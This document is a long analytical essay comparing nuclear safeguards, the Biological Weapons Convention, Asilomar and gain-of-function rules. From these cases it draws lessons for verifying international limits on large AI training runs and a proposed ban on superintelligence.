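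South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and admitted having had them only in 1993. Inspectors had to establish that no material was left over. They reconstructed years of enrichment from the plant's operating records, and weapons experts from nuclear-armed states helped them check the dismantling. The government and people who had run the programme also cooperated, which inspectors in Iraq and North Korea could not count on.

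Mainly in response to Iraq, the IAEA began a review in 1993, and in 1997 its Board approved the model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement for states. It requires participating states to report on uranium mines, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some qualifications, take environmental samples anywhere in the country. By the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states.

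The agency still has no comprehensive method of its own for finding hidden plants. Baker concludes that it depends on apparently irreplaceable tips from national intelligence services, which have satellites and spies. The inspectors add credibility, because other governments may dismiss an accusation from a rival's spies but find it harder to dismiss samples taken by an international body.

Baker finds no known major failure of the system with the Additional Protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared plants. This is encouraging, but few states have tested the newer system with a serious violation, and any violation that went undetected would not be in the record. Lyman notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee finding all undeclared activities. Even so, the agency relaxes some inspections of declared plants once it is satisfied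 that a state has no hidden ones. Kuperman and colleagues think this is risky, because if the agency is wrong about hidden plants, it will also have weakened its checks on declared ones.

### Iran since June 2025

In Iran the inspectors had the expertise but lost their access. Before June 2025 they were inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety.

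On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Later that month, the agency reminded Iran by letter that it aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month (IAEA, 2025). An agreement reached in Cairo in September allowed inspections to resume at some undamaged sites. These included the Bushehr power station and the Tehran research reactor (Associated Press, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, Castanet). Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November.

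In January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no nuclear material had been diverted (IAEA 2026). Iran answered that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. A second war began on 28 February, and in September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

The latest report, dated 13 November 2026, confirms the warning. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors cannot verify the location or state of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or the location of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. They lost continuity of knowledge more than a year ago. The highly enriched uranium was enriched to as much as 60%, so it contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran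 has also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency had planned to inspect it on the day the bombing began and still does not know exactly where it is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the report from the Iranian news site Tabnak, correctly stresses in its introduction that an inability to verify does not prove diversion. In June the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near the Isfahan plant. But safeguards are meant to remove the need to rely on such impressions.

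The case also shows a drawback of the agency's closeness to intelligence services. Iran accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. When the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran suggested that the money might tempt inspectors to spy. Whether or not these complaints are sincere, a government that expects inspection findings to guide or justify an attack has a reason to keep inspectors out.

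### What inspectors could count in AI

AI chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them one by one. If an inspector expects 10,000 chips and finds 9,990, exactly ten are missing, whereas plutonium measurements at reprocessing plants have a 1% error. Data centres would be declared to inspectors, as nuclear facilities are. Electricity demand could help intelligence services find undeclared data centres, much as satellite images helped in North Korea.

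Baker outlines a system of this kind, with separate layers of checks for attempts to send advanced chips to undeclared places, to run them there, and to tamper with them at known sites. Inspectors would also need an opening count of existing chips. If an agreement came after companies had sold large numbers of them, inspectors would have to reconstruct past production, as in South Africa, which would require the manufacturers' sales records and some way to trace resold chips.

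Inspectors would also need an equivalent of the significant quantity. They could define it as a number of chips running for a certain time, but they would have to lower it regularly, as with any compute threshold. The timeliness goal would have to be shorter than a training run, because a finished model is much harder to contain than an unfinished one.

Material accounting doesn't work for a model's weights, because it detects theft by finding that some of the stock is missing. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. The same is true of algorithms, which a researcher can memorize and take to another employer. Access logs and computer security could help protect both, but an inspector cannot count the copies that already exist elsewhere.

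Hardware checks also do not reveal what a model will do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they occur. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's inner workings, has not produced evidence that experts would generally accept. This affects some rules that states might want, such as Baker's example of stopping a training run once the model reaches a set score on a benchmark of its ability to attack computer systems. Inspectors could establish from the chips that a large run was under way, but someone would have to test the model to know whether it had reached that score.

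### Would it be manageable?

Baker argues that, with preparation, states could verify limits on large-scale AI training. He considers the difficulties manageable in the sense that, for each one, at least one nuclear agreement succeeded despite a similar or greater difficulty.

He answers three likely objections. Governments and companies would worry about their secrets, but nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Inspections would cost money and interrupt work, but he roughly estimates that these direct costs would be no higher than those states already accept for nuclear safeguards, as long as the rules cover only compute-intensive development in data centres. There are few legal powers or precedents for inspecting AI, but the strongest nuclear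 systems all grew out of weaker ones. International safeguards, for example, covered only research reactors before they extended to all of a state's nuclear facilities.

Much of this argument depends on the preparations. Baker wants mechanisms on the chips themselves that would let inspectors verify how a developer used them without exposing its data or software. He cites work by Shavit suggesting that this may be technically feasible, but says it needs more research. He also wants to prevent anyone from using ordinary consumer chips to get around the rules. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, so that they could expand it quickly if political support appeared. Baker concedes that states were likely to tolerate a smaller burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a relatively low priority when he wrote in 2023.

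He matches each difficulty with whichever nuclear agreement handled it, but even with the preparations, an AI agreement would face all of them at once. Missile inspectors could also do much of their work by counting and measuring objects, while an AI inspector must establish what a chip has been computing. His argument is persuasive for large training runs on known hardware, but much less so for stolen weights or small projects that use published methods.

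The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, relies on more openness than any nuclear inspectorate has had. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) and delay its development until 2040. All AI research becomes public, which is meant to let governments understand what developers are doing and enforce limits on it, while dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* describes this plan as a recommendation, not as a best guess about what will happen.

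Safeguards have never solved the problem of inspectors depending on owners who have reasons to withhold information, as they did at Tokai and Resende. Plan A would address this by publishing all research, so that any government could train its inspectors on the methods the companies use. An undisclosed method would itself be a breach, much as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. But the same publications would help anyone who wanted to run a secret project, who would then need only the chips. Open research would therefore make the scheme depend more on accounting for hardware and finding undeclared data centres.

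It would also depend on keeping that accounting unbroken. If inspectors return to Iran and find all 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, they can measure it and largely restore the account, because uranium that is still there has not gone into a bomb. But inspectors who lost access to a data centre for a year might find every chip still in place and not know whether the operator had used them to train a forbidden model and sent the weights elsewhere. Counting the chips would not resolve this unless the chips had also kept a record that the operator could not alter.

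## A ban without inspection: the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors like those Iran's government shut out. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and 189 states had joined by 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its predecessor, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had prohibited only the use of such weapons. Members of the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

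### Why the same laboratory can be lawful or unlawful

Article I of the convention forbids biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Diplomats and analysts call this test the general purpose criterion. The convention contains no list of forbidden organisms. *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), one of Richard Guthrie's daily reports on the treaty's meetings, explains that everything relevant is prohibited unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Article I also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use such agents or toxins in war.

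A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it breaks the treaty if the same staff grow the same strain in the same vessels for a weapon. An inspector can learn something from the quantity, because a vaccine laboratory has no use for tonnes of bacteria, but a small amount fits either purpose. Defensive research is even harder to judge, because a government may say it needs to make a little of a weapon to learn how to protect people from it.

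This wording has lasted well. When the members met in August 2026, their chairman pointed to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously found in nature. The convention already covered those viruses, because its ban does not depend on what an organism is or who designed it. But a rule about purpose requires someone to judge intentions. The American consultants of 1946 had tried to avoid this by making every unauthorised uranium mine a breach.

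### What the convention has in place of inspectors

| Mechanism | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review conferences | Members meet every five years to assess the treaty and consider new science | They decide by consensus |
| Confidence-building measures | Since 1987 members have been expected to report each year on laboratories, biodefence, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants | Nobody checks the reports, and many states do not send one |
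| Complaints to the Security Council | A member that suspects a breach can ask for an investigation | Any permanent member can veto it |
| Implementation Support Unit | It has handled the annual reports and other administration since 2006 | It began with three full-time staff and cannot investigate |

The first formal complaint to the Security Council came only in 2022, when Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work and asked the Council to set up a commission to investigate. Russia and China voted in favour; the United States, Britain and France voted against; and the other ten members abstained. Most governments thought the allegation baseless, but good evidence would probably not have changed the result, because the accused state or its ally had a veto.

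### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official papers. It then enlarged the weapons programme it had promised to end. From 1973, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation whose institutes and factories also made vaccines and other medical products.

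*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts Biopreparat's staff at over 50,000, a figure taken from earlier accounts. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people, roughly half of them at Biopreparat, so the 50,000 may include people in military and agricultural institutes. The programme stockpiled anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles.

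In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, and got the same answer. It did not complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet doctors were still presenting the meat explanation to American audiences in 1988. By then the Soviet Union had begun to submit its annual declarations, which left out the weapons work.

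Defectors helped expose the secret programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western governments had imagined. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied that the work was offensive, but the visitors left convinced that it was. In 1992 Alibek defected to the United States, and President Yeltsin publicly acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. His government admitted that the offensive programme had continued after 1972 and ordered an end to it. Russia also agreed to let British and American experts visit non-military sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and the main military laboratories stayed closed to the experts.

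Wasil and colleagues conclude that the convention failed to detect the programme because it had no robust verification and relied on states to report on themselves. This explanation is correct but incomplete. The Soviet government would hardly have signed a treaty that opened Biopreparat to foreigners, so the practical alternative in 1972 may have been no treaty. Inspectors might also have missed the programme, since many of its buildings had a genuine civilian use. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

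### Iraq's growth medium

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme, but under conditions that no ordinary treaty provides. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and gave a special commission the right to go almost anywhere. Iraq admitted only to a small research effort. For several years the inspectors found buildings and equipment that a weapons programme could have used, but no weapons.

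The inspectors then looked at what Iraq had bought. Suppliers' records showed that in 1988 it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria. Hospitals use it to diagnose infections, but Iraq's hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. About 17 tonnes were missing. Iraqi officials said that rioters had destroyed the medium after it was sent to regional hospitals, but the inspectors did not believe them. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. It did not admit that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with them until after Hussein Kamel, the minister who had overseen the programme, defected that August.

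The inspectors' method was close to nuclear material accounting. They could not count bacteria, so they compared purchases of an ordinary input with any lawful need for it. This worked because the purchases far exceeded that need, the suppliers were abroad and willing to share their records, and Iraq, having lost a war, couldn't simply expel the inspectors.

### Did the United States lose the ability to recognise a weapons programme?

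President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years but kept a defensive programme. The Soviet Union expanded its offensive work from 1973, and American intelligence did not grasp its scale until Pasechnik defected. One possible explanation is that American analysts could no longer recognise an offensive programme because their own country had stopped running one.

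American intelligence on Soviet biological weapons was no better before the United States ended its own offensive program, which counts against that claim. An interagency report prepared for Nixon's decision in November 1969 found no useful intelligence on Soviet production or stockpiling of these weapons, and gaps in almost every area of what was known about Soviet research. By then the United States had been doing offensive work of its own for more than a quarter of a century.

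Analysts also recognised signs of violations afterwards. By 1975 American newspapers were reporting official suspicions about new plants in the Soviet Union, based on satellite photographs. In 1980 the American government correctly attributed the Sverdlovsk outbreak to the military laboratory. Some eminent scientists outside the government disagreed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for Nixon's decision, thought the meat explanation plausible in the 1980s. In 1992 he took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. From this data, which Meselson had lacked in the 1980s, the team concluded that the spores had come from the laboratory.

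The Soviet Union never stopped its own biological weapons programme. In his memoir, Alibek recalls that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. So the country with the most practical experience of such weapons also misjudged its rival, believing for about twenty years in an American programme that had ended.

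Britain gave up offensive work in the 1950s, but its specialists kept up their knowledge through defensive research and intelligence work. When they questioned Pasechnik more than thirty years later, they understood what he was telling them and persuaded their own government and then the American one.

Some evidence supports the claim. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in South-East Asia. Many scientists later concluded that the yellow spots on the leaves were bee droppings. More expertise might have prevented the accusation, although political pressure explains it at least as well. Veterans of the old American programme also proved valuable. William Patrick, who had developed weapons at Fort Detrick in the 1960s, helped to question Alibek in 1992, and Richard Spertzel, another Fort Detrick veteran, led the UN's biological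 inspections in Iraq. In the late 1990s the Pentagon built a small production plant from commercial equipment, using harmless organisms, partly to learn whether anyone would notice. Presumably it thought its knowledge of such plants was incomplete.

Three other explanations fit the record better. The first is secrecy, since Biopreparat had a civilian cover and made real civilian products. The second is a shortage of sources, since no senior scientist from the programme had defected before 1989. The third is disbelief. American officials had renounced biological weapons partly because they saw little military use for them, so they may have found it hard to imagine that Moscow would spend so heavily on them.

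The renunciation may have done some harm by making the subject less of a priority for intelligence agencies. But the evidence suggests that the Americans remained uninformed much more because they lacked access than because they lacked skill. This is one case, and some of the intelligence record is still secret. It also covers only about two decades, during which a government could still consult people who had done the work.

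### The protocol of 2001

After the Soviet and Iraqi revelations, members tried to add verification. They set up a group of experts in 1991 to study possible methods, and from 1995 they negotiated a legally binding protocol. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities. An international body would have visited some of these, and a member could have asked it to investigate a suspected breach anywhere, including at an undeclared site.

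In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, quoted by Wasil and colleagues, objected that a state could still hide a large weapons effort at sites it did not have to declare. A violator could also disguise weapons work as vaccine production at a declared site. American officials also feared that visitors would learn the secrets of drug companies and of the country's own biodefence programme.

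These objections conflict, because visits thorough enough to satisfy Mahley would have caught more violators but also exposed more of the companies' secrets. Nobody has found a way around this for biology, where an inspector may need to see the commercially valuable part of a process to know what it makes.

Supporters of the protocol, including Britain and the other members of the European Union, replied that it was never meant to guarantee detection. A violator would have to make false declarations, prepare every site for visitors and risk an investigation, all of which would make cheating harder. Supporters could also point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, under which inspectors routinely visit chemical plants without ruining the industry. Members of that treaty can also demand an inspection at very short notice, which the accused state cannot refuse. But no member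 has ever used this power, so there is little evidence of how the equivalent for biology would have worked.

The Americans had the better argument about detection, since Biopreparat could have declared its vaccine plants and shown visitors only vaccines. But this did not justify rejecting the proposed inspections, because the existing system was even less likely to catch a violator and the United States offered no comparable alternative. The best argument for rejection is that weak inspections let violators point to a clean record. It is a matter of judgement whether this would have helped violators more than the inspections hindered them, and people have argued about it for 25 years.

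### The talks in 2026

In 2022 the members agreed to discuss verification again. They created a working group to recommend measures on seven topics, including compliance, scientific advice and help with peaceful biology. The group was meant to produce a report for the next review conference, in 2027, but its December 2025 session ended without one (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025).

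By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional until everyone accepts the whole report, and the unsettled text includes long-running disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the dispute over transfer controls, in which some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme.

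The members have agreed on little about verification. They clearly agree that the 2027 conference should set up another working group to discuss it, but they have disagreed over what that group may consider. The United States wanted to confine it to the ban and the duty to destroy weapons. Many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, in some cases including the promise of peaceful cooperation. Members also dispute the words "legally-binding", and Guthrie reports that Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. By the end of August the delegates had settled almost all the paragraphs on what the new group would discuss.

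President Trump drew unexpected attention to the subject in September 2025, when he promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* was more sceptical because no concept note or working paper had followed. That December, American officials held a side event on the idea, and CBW Events (2025) noted that many aspects remained unresolved. AI might help analysts compare trade records, publications and satellite images, much as the inspectors compared Iraq's purchases with its needs, but it can't show them what is inside a building that a government keeps closed.

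The working group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Even an agreement would only produce a plan to discuss verification, more than 50 years after the convention took effect.

### A treaty against superintelligence

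Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence by treaty. Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, he argued that nobody knows how to control systems vastly more capable than humans, and that research on controlling AI is falling further behind AI capabilities. Even if one company found a solution, nothing would stop another from going ahead without it. That September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), he urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

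A ban on training superintelligence would have the same problem as the convention's purpose test, because a company training a superintelligence would use the same kinds of chips, data centres and engineers as one training a commercial model. Unlike the Soviet scientists, who knew they were making weapons, the developers might not know they had broken the rule until the training was over.

Miotti answers that the industrial process behind advanced AI is too big to hide. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one in the Netherlands builds the machines that print them, and one American firm dominates AI chip design. Large data centres use as much power as small cities. He cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used free satellite images to follow the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. He wants a "trust but verify" regime, unlike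 the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Iraq's case supports this approach up to a point. Outsiders can trace chips, like growth medium, through a few suppliers. But Iraq's 39 tonnes of growth medium stood out because its hospitals needed so little. A country with a large AI industry has a lawful use for hundreds of thousands of chips, so a forbidden project could run in a data centre that everyone knows about. To be enforceable, the treaty would probably need a compute threshold or inspectors who can see what the chips are doing. A threshold would forbid some harmless work, and states would bargain over where to set it. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that in conventional arms talks China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

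Miotti concedes that cheaper training could make such projects too small to monitor within a few years, and he treats this as a reason to hurry. It is also a reason to doubt that the ban would last, unless it slowed the research that makes training cheaper. That research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

If the hardware did not reveal a violation, the treaty would have to rely on insiders. Insiders exposed the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, but the first with detailed knowledge did not defect until 16 years after Biopreparat began. A secret AI project might need far fewer people. Researchers at private companies change jobs and talk to journalists more freely than Soviet scientists could, so legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers might work well there, though they would help less in a closed government laboratory.

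The remaining basis for such a ban is self-interest. Miotti argues that no country gains from a technology that could overpower any government's security forces, including its own. He points to a coalition of supporters ranging from Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. He also notes that sceptics once thought nuclear non-proliferation was politically impossible.

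Lewis does not think governments share this view of the danger. To reach an agreement, they would first have to see the same threat and then agree that they must deal with it, and China seems to him confident that it can manage the risks without a pause. He also doubts that outsiders can verify much without a state's consent. His example is the Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that the United States bombed in 1998 based on satellite images and a soil sample. Lewis remembers it as a suspected biological weapons plant, but the American allegation concerned nerve gas. The evidence proved too weak, and an AI treaty enforced by threats would carry the same risk of acting on a mistake.

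Self-interest has probably helped the biological ban more than it would help a ban on superintelligence. Guthrie credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. But Lewis points out that these weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, so most governments gave up little by renouncing them. A government that expected to control a superintelligence would give up a great deal by accepting a ban. It would have to believe Miotti's warning and believe that its rivals did too. Alibek and his colleagues did not believe Nixon even when he was telling the truth, and the convention gave them no way to check.

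In 1972 governments banned biological weapons first and left verification for later, when any single member could block it. To avoid the same problem, an AI treaty such as Miotti's ban would need to include inspectors, access to chip records and rules for suspected breaches in its original text, when states that want the ban can still make these terms a condition of joining.

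## Rules written by the scientists themselves: from Asilomar to gain-of-function research

In February 1975, a month before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on rules for their own experiments. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that nation states made the convention, whereas individual scientists organised the meeting. The biologists had halted some of their work, and within about seven months they agreed on terms for resuming it. People have recommended the same sequence for other technologies ever since. Influenza researchers tried it in 2012 with much less success.

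### The pause of 1974 and the containment levels

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium might pick up genes from a tumour virus, escape from the laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other would attach genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered gene cloning, also signed. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although no law required them to.

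The letter also called for the meeting at Asilomar. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 from the press. Attendance was by invitation, and most of those invited were doing the research or planning to. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day. On the last day the participants debated it section by section and voted on amendments by show of hands.

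The scientists at Asilomar agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four classes of risk and listed experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Risk | Typical experiment | Laboratory | Host bacteria and gene carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Ordinary clinical practice, such as laboratory coats and no eating | No special requirement |
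| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Staff-only access, and safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Negative air pressure, gloves and filters | Ones that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Airlocks, showers, and treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested ones that grow only in the laboratory |
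| Deferred | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | None judged adequate | None judged adequate |

The meeting's best idea, shown in the last column, was that researchers might be allowed to work in a simpler, cheaper laboratory if they could show that a weakened bacterium would die outside it. This gave them an incentive to make the work safer. Participants promised to share the weakened strains freely. They also called the classes provisional, because they knew very little about how well laboratory bacteria survived in the wild, and recommended research to find out.

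### Who and what was missing

*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, by Matthew Cobb of the University of Manchester, considers three scientists who were absent from Asilomar. Cobb thinks Francis Crick would have made little difference, since he had no practical knowledge of the techniques. Niels Jerne, an immunologist on the organising committee, apparently fell ill. If he had come, he might have strengthened the position of James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, who opposed both the pause and any declaration. The absence of Matthew Meselson, who later investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak, draws attention to biological weapons, which the organisers had deliberately taken off the agenda.

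*Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) reports that the organizers knew many participants were worried about weapons, but feared an alarmist reaction and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered the matter. The argument was poor because scientists at the Soviet agency Biopreparat later applied genetic engineering to weapons agents.

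The organisers also excluded the engineering of human beings, which had dominated public debate a few years earlier. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, quotes a letter that Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, sent to Berg just before the meeting. Quade reminded Berg that prominent scientists had urged the public to discuss the moral, legal and political implications, and wanted answers. Nobody at Asilomar represented members of the public like him. Michigan Public (2025) says a few lawyers attended, and their warnings about legal liability are said to have focused the participants' attention.

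Susan Wright, a historian of genetic engineering, sees these omissions as essential to the plan. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, she calls Asilomar "an inherently political event" meant to support an earlier decision that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, would develop voluntary controls. In her view, questions about military, industrial and medical uses would have interfered with this plan. She is probably right about the effect, whatever the organisers intended. A four-day meeting could agree on airlocks and weakened bacteria because it discussed little else, but the narrow agenda also left nobody in particular responsible for the larger questions.

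### Rules attached to grants

The scientists at Asilomar did not decide how to enforce their rules. The draft statement had a section on enforcement, but the participants never discussed it, and the organisers moved an outline of a monitoring scheme to an appendix. In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that turned the four classes into detailed standards for laboratories and host organisms, and it made compliance a condition of its grants. Universities had to set up biosafety committees to review experiments. A researcher who broke the rules risked the university's funding as well as their own, which gave colleagues a reason to watch one another.

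The rules spread abroad too. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientists' body, helped shape guidelines on both sides of the ocean. Local politicians were less willing to leave the matter to scientists. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

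From 1978 NIH repeatedly relaxed the guidelines, as experiments suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. Asilomar has a good reputation mainly because researchers had overestimated the danger, so they gave up little by being cautious and the rules never faced a severe test. The guidelines are still a "term and condition of award", according to NIH's summary of proposed changes (2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited views until 19 October on a replacement that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens.

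### Influenza and the second round of pauses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, disclosed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary halt to such work, which was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that new American rules followed in February 2013.

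In 1974, Berg's committee asked for a pause before anyone had done the experiments it feared most, whereas the influenza researchers paused after they had their results, which journals published in full in 2012. Their pause did not produce an agreed scale of risk either. NIH might have stopped both influenza projects, but it had approved and funded them.

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and smallpox samples at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It also asked already-funded researchers to pause this work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, 10 of which later received exemptions. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services added a layer of review, described in The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government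 funding* (2017).

That review was narrow, because the department's committee saw only the proposals a funding agency referred to it. By early 2023 it had examined three. The government kept the reviewers' names secret, and the public learned from journalists that the committee had cleared further bird flu work by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

The COVID-19 pandemic increased the pressure for stricter rules. People disagree about whether the evidence points to a laboratory or to wild or farmed animals as the source of the virus. In May 2024 the White House published a policy covering more experiments, though fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal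 funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. That deadline passed, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the subject, called the delay "very disappointing" (Reason, 2025). The new policy appeared in July 2026.

### The rules of 2026

United States Government (2026), the new policy, abandons lists of named pathogens and applies to any biological agent. It defines seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, or recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. Research that only might produce one needs a special review:

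1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal falls into either category.
2. If it may do so, the researcher and a panel at the same institution weigh its risks and benefits before applying for money.
3. If the agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the forbidden category.
4. A single national review body recommends a decision, normally within 90 days.
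5. The agency decides, and the institution's panel checks the project at least once a year.

The national body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is harmless. After a false declaration, a researcher or institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a summary by lawyers, adds that institutions may be liable under the law against false claims on public money.

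The policy's weak point is the boundary between research that needs review and research that is forbidden. Research needs review if experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome and is forbidden if the risk is "substantial", but the policy has no test for telling these apart. The ban is absolute, except that readers must weigh the benefits of work that leads to medical treatments. Asilomar's classes were also rough, but a researcher could look up an experiment and find the laboratory it needed.

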